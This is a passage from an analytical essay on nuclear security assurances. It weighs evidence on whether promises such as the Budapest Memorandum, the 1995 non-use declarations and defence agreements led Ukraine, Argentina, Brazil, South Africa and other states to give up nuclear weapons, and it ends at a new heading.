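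The word may have mattered more to people who had not taken part in the talks. WISE's *NPT and East Europe*, a report by an anti-nuclear group, quotes one diplomat as saying at the time that Ukraine would get "a special piece of paper which they can sell at home". A title that promised guarantees would have been easier to sell. The remark is anonymous and comes from someone with an interest in playing down the promise, but it fits Tarasiuk's hope that Bush's letter would win over parliament.

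Lawyers and historians also disagree about whether the memorandum binds its signatories. Kimball calls it a political document rather than a treaty. Budjeryn told Arms Control Today in 2022 that its guarantees were not legally binding, but argued the opposite in the Forum for Ukrainian Studies' *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*. The memorandum appears in the Wikimedia Commons' *United Nations Treaty Collection. Volume 3007. I-52241*, but publication there does not settle its status. The dispute matters less for the ban on force, because the UN Charter already bound Russia to that. A treaty with the same wording would still have lacked a penalty for breaking the ban.

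### What the signatories had to do

The memorandum runs to six short paragraphs. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter
- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used"
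- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-weapon state
- consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The first three paragraphs of the Budapest Memorandum restate the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European states, the United States and Canada accepted one another's borders. The next two restate promises that all non-nuclear members of the NPT already had. Only the duty to consult was new. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, has since claimed that the memorandum's only obligation is not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. In a Kyiv Post commentary, Cohen answers him by quoting its first two paragraphs.

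The Budapest Memorandum did not require any signatory to send troops or weapons to Ukraine, or to impose sanctions on a state that attacked it. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and the United Kingdom could meet their obligations by going to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto, and by calling a consultation, which Russia did not attend.

The texts show how little two years of negotiation had changed.

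| | Draft US–Russian statement, December 1992 | Ukraine's draft treaty, June 1993 | Budapest Memorandum, December 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States making the promise | United States and Russia | All five nuclear-weapon states | United States, Russia and United Kingdom |
| Borders, force and economic pressure | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Response to an attack on Ukraine | Take any aggression to the Security Council | Joint measures against a violator, with help for Ukraine and sanctions | Seek Security Council action over aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" |
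| Consultations | None | Whenever Ukraine's security is under threat | When a question arises about the commitments |
| Legal form | Joint statement | Treaty | Memorandum of disputed legal status |

The promise became weaker in one respect. The 1992 draft covered any aggression, but the most natural reading of the Security Council paragraph in the final text is that it covers only nuclear aggression. A draft from the United States, Russia and Britain, held in the National Security Archive, already has the narrower wording.

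Russia's part of the promise improved because Russia now accepted Ukraine's existing borders without limiting this to the Commonwealth of Independent States, in a document that two other nuclear powers also signed. Ukraine's government mainly feared Russian claims on its territory, so this mattered more to it than the paragraphs on nuclear weapons.

### The promise against the rest of the package

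Ukraine had political promises from all five nuclear-weapon states by June 1993, but it did not join the NPT for another eighteen months. The wording of the promises changed little in that time, so something else probably explains most of the change in Ukraine's position.

Much of what Ukraine got in return for the weapons was material. It was to receive fuel in exchange for the uranium in its warheads, including the tactical warheads that had already been removed. The United States arranged an advance payment to Russia's nuclear ministry to get deliveries started. Ukraine also won relief from its oil and gas debts, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024). On his sixth day in office, Clinton had called Kravchuk and offered $175 million for dismantlement, and Bogden puts American development aid at $700 million by 1994. The compensation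 was also a matter of principle, because paying for the warheads meant accepting that they had been Ukraine's.

Refusing to give up the weapons would have been expensive for Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2014) reports that Ukraine could not get restructuring funds from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank until it agreed to join the NPT and transfer the warheads. The confidential British message describes "tough talking" in which money for dismantlement also depended on progress towards the NPT and START I. Russia supplied Ukraine's gas, oil and reactor fuel, and could have cut them off. Ukraine's economy was shrinking, and strikes in the Donbas coalfield in the summer of 1993 added to the pressure for a settlement.

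The NPT made this pressure legitimate. More than 160 states belonged to the treaty by then, and it had no category for new nuclear-weapon states. Budjeryn and Bunn argue in the Belfer Center's summary that without the treaty, Ukrainians might have thought a nuclear arsenal would bring them status rather than make them a pariah. According to the archive's summary of Zlenko's report, his ministry examined the consequences of staying out of the treaty and advised the prime minister that Ukraine should join.

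In polls, only about a third of Ukrainians supported keeping the weapons as a deterrent. Garnett notes that some 11 million of Ukraine's 51 million people were ethnic Russians, and that many citizens, Russian or not, found it hard to imagine Russia as an enemy to deter with nuclear weapons. Most generals opposed a nuclear force because it would have used up the money they needed to house and train their troops.

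These reasons are strong enough that Ukraine would probably have given up the weapons eventually without the memorandum, but it is less certain that it would have done so by 1996. Parliament had delayed disarmament once, and the government needed something to show those who feared Russia. Knopf suggests the assurances could have helped in that domestic argument, even though the officials who negotiated them had little confidence in their strength.

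Ukraine asked for a binding security guarantee, failed to get one and disarmed anyway, so a guarantee was not a condition of its disarmament. No one knows whether it would have disarmed without the weaker security assurances it did receive, because the United States never withheld them.

### Garnett, Budjeryn and Bogden on the bargain

Knopf reports that Garnett, presenting the Ukrainian case at the 2009 workshop, said the assurances played a major role in persuading Ukraine but worked only because they were part of a larger strategy of diplomacy and economic incentives. Garnett's 1995 article had instead listed four main factors: Ukraine's population and politics, Russian pressure, the change in American policy, and relations between the president and parliament. It mentioned security assurances as one of the things that the change in American policy made it possible to offer. Garnett had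 worked on that policy himself, which may have inclined him to see it as decisive.

Budjeryn gives more weight to what kind of country Ukraine wanted to be. In her account, Ukraine was a new democracy leaving an empire and wanted to join the international community on good terms. Its leaders wanted a fair settlement more than they wanted the weapons, and she thinks they got one and were right to give the weapons up. But she and Bunn also call security central from the outset, and Budjeryn's *Security for Disarmament* describes the search for a binding American commitment as earnest but unsuccessful.

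Bogden thinks the United States pressed Ukraine into a bad bargain. He points out that Kravchuk told Clinton in 1993 that he feared "the dismemberment of the country", with separate autonomy for Donetsk and other regions, and that the warning had no effect on American policy. American officials also refused a Ukrainian proposal to keep only the most modern weapons. In later research, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023), he found that they had lobbied European governments to keep Ukraine out of security arrangements outside NATO. According to Berfrois' review *When Ukraine Went Denuclear*, Yuri Kostenko, a member of parliament who worked on disarmament, similarly argues in his own history that Ukraine did badly because it accepted American and Russian reasoning about why it had to disarm.

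The evidence that the United States pressed Ukraine is convincing, and Budjeryn does not dispute it. It also weakens the case that the promise changed Ukraine's decision, because the harder the United States pressed, the less the promise was needed to persuade Ukraine.

Whether the bargain was bad depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bogden suggests that Western governments might have come to see a nuclear Ukraine as too dangerous to let fail, and supported it. He quotes Pifer, a defender of the memorandum, as saying that Ukraine had the expertise to gain control of the weapons. But expertise would not have protected Ukraine while it was gaining control. Budjeryn and Bunn think Russia would at least have tried to sabotage the effort and might have used force. They think Ukraine might have lost its independence. Ukraine might have got firmer promises, perhaps by keeping some weapons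 for longer, but Bogden does not indicate that any government was ready to offer them.

### Why Belarus and Kazakhstan needed less persuading

Hoffman writes in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine "struck the identical bargain" in Budapest. They reached it in very different ways, so comparing them helps show what the bargain contributed.

Belarus set no conditions for giup up its weapons, and it had no dispute with Russia that a promise about borders would have eased. It ratified START I in February 1993 and joined the NPT that summer, more than a year before the Budapest Memorandum. Alexander Lukashenko, who became president in 1994, hinted at keeping some missiles, but according to Pifer nobody in Russia or the West saw this as a serious risk. By the end of 1994 Belarus had sent 45 of its 81 missiles to Russia, and the rest soon followed.

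Kazakhstan was less certain at first. President Nursultan Nazarbayev favoured giving up the weapons, but in early 1992 he followed Ukraine's harder line, and Russian officials thought he might try to keep some of them. By May he had returned to his original view. Kazakhstan ratified START I in July 1992 and joined the NPT in February 1994, ten months before it received its memorandum. START I also made the missiles easier to give up, because it required the former Soviet side to scrap half of its 308 launchers for the SS-18, its largest missile. Scrapping the 104 in Kazakhstan could achieve two-thirds of that cut.

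Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the NPT before the assurances were signed, so neither government insisted on having the signed document first. Both may have expected assurances, however, because Washington had recognised that it would have to offer them to all three states, according to War on the Rocks. The dates therefore do not prove that Belarus and Kazakhstan would have joined without them.

Ukraine insisted on security assurances, and it also had the most to fear from Russia. Both countries claimed the Black Sea Fleet. Russia wanted to keep its naval bases in Crimea and was slow to mark out the common border, and many Russians did not accept that Ukraine was a separate country. Ukraine's hard bargaining fits Knopf's finding about the most worried states. But all three states disarmed within about two years of one another, although only Ukraine had bargained hard over the assurances. Shared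 pressure from Washington, Moscow and the NPT explains that outcome better than the assurances do.

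## Non-use promises to all non-nuclear states, and programmes ended without them

Two of the six paragraphs in the Budapest Memorandum only repeated promises that every non-nuclear member of the NPT already had. These general promises are the hardest kind to test, because there are almost no states without them to use as a comparison. The evidence has to come from what governments gave up to get them, and from whether governments that ended nuclear programmes waited for them.

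### Decades of demand

Non-aligned governments have asked for a binding promise of non-use since the NPT negotiations, which suggests they value one. According to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a dispute over the lack of such promises helped prevent the 1990 review conference from agreeing on a final declaration. *More Than Words*, an article written after the United States first voted against a UN resolution calling for talks on a binding promise, argues that the American refusal encourages more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

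Asking for a promise at the United Nations requires little of a state, however. NTI records that Pakistan has introduced a resolution on the subject every year since 1990. Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has never joined the NPT. Its main worry was India, and a treaty among the five recognised nuclear powers would not have bound India.

In 2005, Spector and Ohlde examined what states did when a binding promise was available. Of the 112 members of the Non-Aligned Movement that could claim one under the NPT, all but 23 lay in an existing or planned nuclear-weapon-free zone. The African zone treaty added few obligations to those of the NPT, yet nine years after opening for signature it was nine ratifications short of entering into force. Egypt was withholding ratification because Israel had not given up its nuclear weapons. Spector and Ohlde thought the nuclear powers could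 fairly cite the African delay as a sign that the demand for binding promises lacked urgency. In Southeast Asia, none of the five nuclear powers had signed the zone's protocol, mainly because they thought the zone covered too much ocean, and the two sides had not found a compromise.

Most African governments had no nuclear-armed enemy and plenty of other business, which may explain the delay, and the treaty did enter into force in 2009. But this explanation is also evidence against the promise as a cause of restraint, because a government in no hurry to obtain the promise is unlikely to build a bomb for lack of it.

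### What the 1995 declarations bought

The Security Council adopted Resolution 984 on 11 April 1995, six days before the NPT extension conference opened. Finaud (2017) writes in *Why New Thinking is Needed on Negative Security Assurances* that the Council did so to make an indefinite extension easier. In a briefing for the British think tank BASIC, Ingram (2018) likewise treats that year's declarations as part of a diplomatic offensive. The nuclear powers evidently thought the promises would help, but this does not show that the promises changed any other government's position.

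No roll call can settle the matter, because the conference extended the treaty on 11 May without a vote, once it was clear that a majority favoured extension. It also adopted a stronger review process, a set of principles on disarmament and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The principles included a line that members should consider further steps on assurances, possibly a binding treaty, so the April declarations had not satisfied everyone.

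When governments recall what secured the extension, they tend to name something other than security assurances. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) calls the Middle East resolution an essential part of the package that persuaded the Arab states. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also described it as essential to the extension. In June 2026, at a Conference on Disarmament session on security assurances, an Iranian diplomat went further and said that states had approved the extension on condition that the Middle East became a nuclear-weapon-free zone (Sayyadnejad, 2026, *Statement by Representative of the Islamic Republic of Iran before the Plenary*). Belgium told the 2026 review conference that the promise of a nuclear test ban had been instrumental, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

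These recollections come thirty years after the event, mostly from governments that want something they have not received. The declarations had already been delivered, so nobody had reason to complain about them. Spector and Ohlde also report a legal argument, which the United States rejects, that the declarations became binding because non-nuclear states relied on them when they accepted the extension. These accounts contain no example of a government whose position depended on the declarations.

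Any government that the declarations persuaded was deciding only how long the treaty should last. The alternative to extending it indefinitely was to extend it for one or more fixed periods, during which non-nuclear members would still have had to forgo nuclear weapons. Libya, which the declarations covered, decided to revive its nuclear work that same year.

### Argentina and Brazil

Three countries that ended or redirected nuclear programmes between 1983 and 1991 allow a firmer test, because the dates of their decisions can be compared with the dates of the promises.

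| | Argentina | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it had | A secretly built enrichment plant, but no known decision to make a bomb | A secret military enrichment programme and a shaft apparently meant for a test | Six bombs |
| Turned away from weapons | 1983–90 | 1985–90 | 1989–91 |
| Joined the NPT | February 1995 | September 1998 | July 1991 |
| Zone treaty took effect for it | January 1994 | May 1994 | 2009 |
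| Binding promise of non-use | 1994, from all five powers | 1994, from all five powers | 2009, at first from three of the five |

Argentina's military government announced in November 1983 that it had secretly built a plant to enrich uranium. A few weeks later it handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, who put the nuclear programme under civilian control. Brazil's armed forces had been running a secret programme since the late 1970s, and civilians took office there in 1985. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that looked like a test site at an air force base. That November he and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor, renounced all nuclear explosions, including supposedly peaceful ones. The next year the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

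Argentina and Brazil could have had a binding promise of non-use much earlier. All five nuclear-weapon states had ratified the protocol to the Latin American zone treaty by 1979, and the protocol covered any country in the region for which the treaty was in force. Neither Argentina nor Brazil took up the offer until 1994.

Argentina had an unusually good reason to want a non-use promise from Britain. The two countries fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and some British warships sailed south with nuclear depth charges on board, as the British defence ministry acknowledged in 2003. Ratifying the zone treaty would have made Britain's promise to Argentina legally binding, but Argentina waited nearly twelve years to do so. The promise did not prompt it to ratify, perhaps because its leaders doubted that Britain would keep it or thought a British nuclear attack was never likely.

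The two governments did bargain over inspections. In 1992, at the request of Argentina, Brazil and Chile, the zone's members amended the treaty to give the International Atomic Energy Agency sole authority over special inspections, which eased worries about industrial secrets. All three countries brought the treaty into force for themselves only after this change.

Better relations between Argentina and Brazil explain their restraint more convincingly. They had not fought each other since 1852, and the rivalry was already easing under their military governments, which settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. The return of civilian rule therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although it sped up the improvement in relations. Etel Solingen puts more weight on economics, arguing that leaders who wanted foreign trade and investment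 had reason to drop nuclear projects that were costly and aroused suspicion. That argument fits Menem and Collor better than Alfonsín.

The reassurance that mattered in this case came from the neighbour. In 1987 Alfonsín showed the Brazilian president, José Sarney, around the enrichment plant that the generals had hidden, and Sarney returned the invitation the following year. A government planning a bomb would have been reluctant to open such a plant to its rival, so the visits were far more informative, in Kydd's sense, than a declaration from Washington or Moscow. They also addressed the threat each country had worried about, which the five powers' promises did not cover.

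### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It produced them between the late 1970s and 1989, when the non-use declarations of 1978 were available to any state that joined the NPT. President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and ordered an end to the programme in February 1990. South Africa had dismantled the bombs by the time it joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk first told parliament about them in March 1993.

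South Africa is very unlikely to have disarmed in exchange for a promise, because it could hardly bargain over weapons it denied having. In September 1990 its foreign minister said that it would join the NPT if other states in southern Africa made the same commitment, and several neighbours did so over the following year. He set no condition about the nuclear powers' promises.

De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built the bombs because the Soviets were expanding in the region, Cuban troops were in Angola and it could not rely on outside help. By 1990 much of that danger had passed. A December 1988 agreement provided for the Cubans to leave, and Namibia was about to become independent. A promise of nuclear non-use would have done little about the original threat, because the Cuban and Angolan forces were conventional.

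De Klerk's speech, made three years after the decision, is imperfect evidence of why he took it. He was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule, and his government may not have wanted its successor to inherit nuclear weapons. Sanctions over apartheid had earlier made joining the NPT seem pointless, but they were less of an obstacle now that he was dismantling apartheid. The dates fit all of these motives and are too close together to show which mattered most.

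De Klerk's remark about outside help suggests that South Africa might have valued a positive assurance more than a promise of non-use. Its nuclear strategy was to reveal the bomb in a crisis so that Western governments would step in. But no Western government was likely to promise to defend the apartheid state, so this was never tested.

### Rewarding restraint and helping it last

Finaud describes non-use promises as "incentives (or rewards)" for joining the NPT. A promise can reward a decision already made, but to be an incentive it has to influence the decision beforehand. In all three countries the binding promise came after the decision. It could still have been an incentive if leaders had expected it, but Argentina and Brazil showed no interest in a promise they could have had by asking.

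A promise might also help restraint last, because later governments could cite it against anyone who wants to restart a programme. The dates above do not rule this out. South Africa is a partial test. For eighteen years after joining the NPT, it had only declarations that the nuclear powers could revise, plus whatever weaker obligation those powers took on by signing the African protocol. No South African government tried to rebuild the bomb, so a fully binding promise was not necessary to keep the country non-nuclear, though the looser promises may have helped.

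Brazil and South Africa now belong to the New Agenda Coalition, which presses for binding assurances. They seem to think the nuclear powers owe these assurances to countries that have already given up nuclear weapons.

### The argument from prestige

A promise of non-use might also work without any government asking for it, by lowering the prestige of nuclear weapons, which Sagan thought had helped lead France to build the bomb. Ingram similarly argues that when nuclear powers refuse to make such promises, nuclear threats start to look like a useful and therefore attractive tool of statecraft. New Zealand told the 2026 conference that language resembling a nuclear threat feeds the desire to acquire nuclear weapons. Lower prestige could have made restraint easier for Alfonsín or de Klerk even if neither ever thought about a non-use declaration.

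The current promises convey that message poorly because they have exceptions, which Finaud describes. In a 2002 policy review, the United States named Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as possible targets, although none of them had nuclear weapons at the time. In its 2010 review, it ruled out nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack by a state that keeps its NPT obligations, but reserved the right to reconsider if biological weapons became more dangerous. France's 2015 wording excludes any state that breaks its commitments on weapons of mass destruction. On Finaud's reading, Syria could therefore become a legitimate target for French nuclear weapons without having attacked France.

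Each exception implies that nuclear weapons are useful against lesser dangers, which contradicts the argument from prestige. The exceptions also apply mainly to the governments most likely to want a bomb, so the promise is firmest for states that were never going to build one. The prestige of nuclear weapons may well have declined since de Gaulle's time, but the NPT and the long halt in testing are at least as likely as the promises to have caused this.

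### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members took up the subject again in New York between 27 April and 22 May 2026. The agenda, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, had a separate item on security assurances, with Resolutions 255 and 984 listed under it.

Members differed widely on assurances in one committee session, according to the United Nations transcript. Algeria called unilateral declarations insufficient and claimed a right to binding assurances. The Palestinian delegate wanted a universal, unconditional and irrevocable promise. South Korea, which is under the American nuclear umbrella, asked for stronger assurances for states that comply with the treaty, and Spain said that assurances could strengthen the non-proliferation regime. France recalled the promises it had already made and repeated its willingness to move towards signing the Southeast Asian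 protocol. The American statement did not mention assurances, and neither did the joint statement that Britain read out for itself, France and the United States.

The drafts became weaker as the conference went on. In mid-May the text still called on the nuclear powers to declare that they would never use nuclear weapons first, a pledge that would have protected every non-nuclear state. The United States and Russia objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. By the fourth revision, the text no longer included that call or the stronger wording on binding assurances, as the United Nations summary records. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments. The Arab Group complained that the final draft left out negative assurances,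 according to Rauf.

The conference broke down, chiefly over a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons, and produced no new commitment on assurances. Iran had wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Eleven days later, in Geneva, Sayyadnejad asked the nuclear powers for an irrevocable promise not to use nuclear weapons against states like Iran. Such a promise would not have covered the American and Israeli attacks, which used conventional weapons.

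## Comparisons across many states: case surveys and statistics

One country's decision can depend on circumstances peculiar to it, such as Ukraine's inherited missiles or the end of apartheid in South Africa, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many states. But nearly all of their comparisons measure alliances, and the regression that comes closest to measuring promises not to attack uses a poor proxy for such promises.

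### Two surveys of cases

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, surveyed nearly every country that had considered or completed a nuclear weapons programme. He wrote the survey for a 2007 conference in Paris and updated it for the 2009 workshop. According to Knopf, Tertrais concluded that defence pacts with a nuclear umbrella had dissuaded states from building the bomb. In his view, neither vague or collective promises of help nor promises of non-use made much difference. He advised caution even about bilateral pacts because of the dilemmas they involve.

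Part of Tertrais's evidence for the value of pacts was that many proliferators had lacked a credible guarantee. That fact means little without the comparable figure for other states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 30 states that considered a bomb had no guarantee. If two-thirds of all other states had no guarantee either, guarantees would seem to have made no difference. Tertrais's survey could not supply the figure for other states because it covered only countries that had at least considered a weapon. The same limit affects his verdict on weaker promises, because the survey would leave out any government that a promise had kept from ever considering a bomb.

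Knopf called the survey "quite valuable" as a preliminary effort, but noted that it dealt with each case only briefly and did not build on any existing theory. In his own project, specialists wrote about single countries in depth. Assurances seemed very effective in some cases and had little impact in others. Several of Knopf's fourteen hypotheses received some support, but none did consistently. He concluded that assurances are unlikely to be decisive on their own, though they can help in combination with other tools.

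The project's study of Japan shows that the value of a promise can change while its text stays the same. Yuki Tatsumi found that American protection was important when Japan first committed to the NPT, then mattered less for years, and mattered again once North Korea's nuclear work made Japan worry about the alliance. She also attributed much of Japan's restraint to its "nuclear allergy", which dates from the bombings of 1945. In several other cases, governments cared a good deal about whether they were being treated fairly and whether the promiser had kept its earlier promises. The same words might therefore succeed in one negotiation and fail in another, which is a problem for any study that records only whether a promise existed.

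In the workshop's cases, defence pacts played a larger part than promises of non-use or collective promises of help. Knopf warned that this quite possibly resulted from the choice of cases. The political scientist James Lebovic objected that the selection leaned towards cases of failure. This could happen because a workshop on nuclear decisions will mostly invite papers about countries that had nuclear programmes, where any earlier promise had already failed to prevent some interest in a bomb.

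Knopf presented the difficulty of the cases as an advantage, because a strategy that works on nuclear decisions, where the stakes are highest, probably works elsewhere too. But a hard test is informative mainly when the strategy passes it. The failure of promises in North Korea is little evidence of whether a promise helped keep Peru or Ghana content without a bomb.

But Lebovic's objection does not show that promises work. Adding a hundred countries that never wanted nuclear weapons would raise the success rate without showing that a promise caused any of the successes. Knopf's verdict is best read as applying to states that seriously considered the bomb, which are also the states that nuclear powers most want to influence.

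### What the statistics on alliances measure

Regressions can avoid the gap in Tertrais's sample by including states that never considered a weapon. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to the bomb into three stages. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state that has not yet reached a given stage will do so in a given year. States without a great power's guarantee were more likely to move along the path, as were states under greater external threat. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) separated having a weapons programme from having a finished weapon. They found that security concerns and technical capacity both helped explain which states started programmes.

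Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, concluded that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons. They drew on a statistical comparison of many states and a historical case study of South Korea, and were responding to scholars who doubted that guarantees had any effect.

These findings are less independent than the number of papers suggests. In their introduction to the collection that includes Bleek and Lorber's article, Gartzke and Kroenig explain that some contributors took their measures of nuclear activity from Singh and Way and from Jo and Gartzke. If the original data contain a wrong date, later studies may repeat the error.

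The strength of the commitment seems to matter even among allies. Narang reports in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* that non-nuclear states were less likely to pursue a bomb when their alliance with a nuclear power was more precise and had more developed military institutions. Monteiro and Debs (2014) similarly argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that only very powerful states and weak states without "ironclad" guarantees decide that the bomb is essential to their security. If reassurance weakens gradually as commitments become looser, a bare declaration should reassure very little, but this is an extrapolation because these studies compare strong alliances with weak ones or with none.

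A regression that records only defence pacts does not distinguish a state covered by a Security Council resolution and a promise of non-use from a state with no promise. Since 1995, most states without a nuclear-armed ally have been NPT members that hold such promises, so any effect of alliances in those years is in addition to whatever effect the promises have. The regressions therefore cannot show that the promises are useless, but they also give no reason to think that promises have the same effect as alliances.

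Weaker promises might have the advantage of being less likely to backfire. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that a threatened state may fear entrapment, or being dragged into an unwanted war by its protector. It may then refuse some commitments, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil. Lauren Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* goes further, arguing that a client that believes its protector really would use nuclear weapons may distance itself from the alliance or build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear ones. A promise not to attack carries no such risk, which may be part of its appeal to non-aligned states. But Sukin's evidence comes from a survey experiment about an alliance guarantee in the United Kingdom, which already has nuclear weapons.

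Another survey was about what would happen if an alliance guarantee disappeared. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from sixteen European NATO members rated their support for a national nuclear weapon on a scale from 1 to 5. About half worked or had worked in government.

| Scenario | Average support for acquiring nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| No change in American policy | 1.90 |
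| The country doubles its defence spending over five years | 2.06 |
| The US president refuses to defend the country unless it spends more | 2.18 |
| The US president refuses outright to defend it, or withdraws all American troops | 2.35 |

Most respondents named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not pursuing a bomb. Yet losing the alliance raised their own support for a bomb by less than half a point, and average support remained well below the middle of the scale. Cost, possible sanctions and NPT membership would all remain obstacles. A promise weaker than an alliance would presumably shift opinion by less. However, gaining a promise is not simply the reverse of losing an ally, and respondents did not have to act on their answers.

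### South Korea in the 1970s

A yes-or-no measure of whether a state has an ally leaves out changes within the alliance. South Korea signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1953, and the treaty's text stayed the same throughout the 1970s, but the number of American troops in the country changed.

In 1971, two years after announcing the Guam Doctrine, President Nixon withdrew one of the two American infantry divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers. The South Korean president, Park Chung-hee, began secret work towards a bomb and negotiated with France to buy a plant that could extract plutonium. India's nuclear test in 1974 made Washington more watchful, and American officials pressed South Korea hard to cancel the purchase. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant early the next year. Its interest in a bomb revived when President Carter planned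 to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979.

Bleek and Lorber follow South Korea's case from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s and treat it as support for the value of guarantees. The sequence fits their argument, since the country's interest in a bomb rose as American protection looked less certain. But the United States also threatened to withhold things South Korea badly needed, including finance for nuclear power stations.

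Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, is more sceptical about what alliances can do. He finds that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to stop one that has started. He argues that American forces stationed locally are crucial to making a guarantee believable. He thinks the ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States matters most for ending a programme already under way. The cancellation of the French plant fits that view, because South Korea relied on American technology and credit for its civilian reactors.

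Ladha's *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) found that Japan and Taiwan, like South Korea, moved some way towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite their American guarantees. He still regards guarantees as remarkably useful overall.

South Korea also offers a small test of collective promises. When it ratified the NPT in 1975, it became one of the states that the three powers behind Resolution 255 had said they would help. Carter's plan to withdraw troops still alarmed it two years later. The plan should have worried South Korea less if the resolution had been anything like a substitute for an ally. Even the 1953 treaty, which committed the United States to far more than the resolution did, was not enough to reassure South Korea without American troops.

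### Petrovics's estimate for "limited" agreements

Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* does try to separate promises not to attack from other policies. The paper, which appears never to have gone beyond a draft, compares ten policies that states with nuclear weapons programmes faced between 1945 and 2012, including sanctions, military threats, foreign aid, civilian nuclear cooperation and two kinds of defence agreement.

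The argument behind the comparison resembles Kydd's. A policy affects both the drawbacks of a nuclear programme and the target's view of the sender's intentions. Threats add to the drawbacks but confirm the target's fears, whereas lasting cooperation calms those fears. Petrovics therefore expects cooperation to produce more rollback than coercion does, and coercion to provoke more expansion.

Each observation is one country in one year. The outcome is whether the country's capacity to enrich uranium or extract plutonium rose, fell or stayed the same by the following year. Each plant scores 1 for laboratory scale, 2 for pilot scale and 3 for commercial scale, and a fall in the national total counts as rollback. This measure captures small steps that are missing from older data. The usual coding has Iran pursuing a weapon continuously from 1989, while the plant data also show that it suspended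 work in 2003 and resumed in 2005.

Petrovics treats "limited" defence cooperation agreements as negative security assurances. Rollback followed in 13.68% of the 234 country-years with such an agreement (about 32 cases) and in 6.25% of the 720 without one (about 45 cases). Petrovics describes this as a doubling of the rate.

The raw gap overstates how much evidence there is. A state that signs a ten-year agreement contributes ten observations, although it made only one decision to sign. States with agreements may also differ from other states in other ways. Petrovics's main model controls for the other nine policies, the historical period and the state's record of rollback. In that model, the coefficient for limited agreements is 0.56, with a standard error of 0.48.

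The odds of rollback are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The coefficient of 0.56 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.56, or about 1.75, so an agreement is associated with odds about 75% higher. The 95% interval, 0.56 ± 1.96 × 0.48, gives odds ratios between about 0.7 and 4.5. An agreement might therefore reduce the odds of rollback by nearly a third, do nothing, or more than quadruple them. The estimate is not statistically significant at even the loosest of the paper's three thresholds. Petrovics nevertheless concludes that limited security assurances can signal to a proliferator that it may safely roll back its programme.

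The paper's appendix reports other versions of the model. The odds ratios and intervals below follow from its coefficients and standard errors.

| Model | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.56 (0.48) | 1.75 | 0.7 to 4.5 |
| Fixed effects, which compare each state with itself in other years | 0.77 (0.46) | 2.2 | 0.9 to 5.3 |
| Random effects, which assume that differences between states are unrelated to the policies they face | 1.14 (0.46) | 3.1 | 1.3 to 7.7 |
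| Number of agreements instead of whether one exists | −0.35 (0.40) | 0.7 per agreement | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Multinomial, which analyses rollback and expansion together | 0.99 (0.51) | 2.7 | 1.0 to 7.3 |

Four of the five estimates are positive, which weakly suggests an association, but only the one from the random-effects model is clearly positive. That model is a poor choice to rely on. Petrovics considers such models ill-suited to this question. Most of its 7,208 observations must also come from years in which there was no weapons programme to roll back, because the states in the paper's list had only 1,843 years of nuclear weapons activity between them.

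In the multinomial model, limited agreements are also associated with expansion of nuclear plants (coefficient 1.32, standard error 0.56). The odds ratio is about 3.7, higher than the same model's figure for rollback. Petrovics has doubts about this model too, because nuclear behaviour can reverse from one year to the next, but the result still fits poorly with the theory's claim that cooperation encourages rollback at little risk.

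The coefficient for general defence agreements, which cover more subjects than limited ones, has the opposite sign. It is −0.73 for rollback in the main model, also with a standard error of 0.48. Countries often have both kinds of agreement, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.69, so their effects are hard to separate. For a state with both, the coefficients add up to −0.17, or slightly lower odds of rollback than with neither. If lasting defence cooperation reassures governments, the broader agreements should be at least as favourable to rollback as the narrower ones.

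### What the agreements contain

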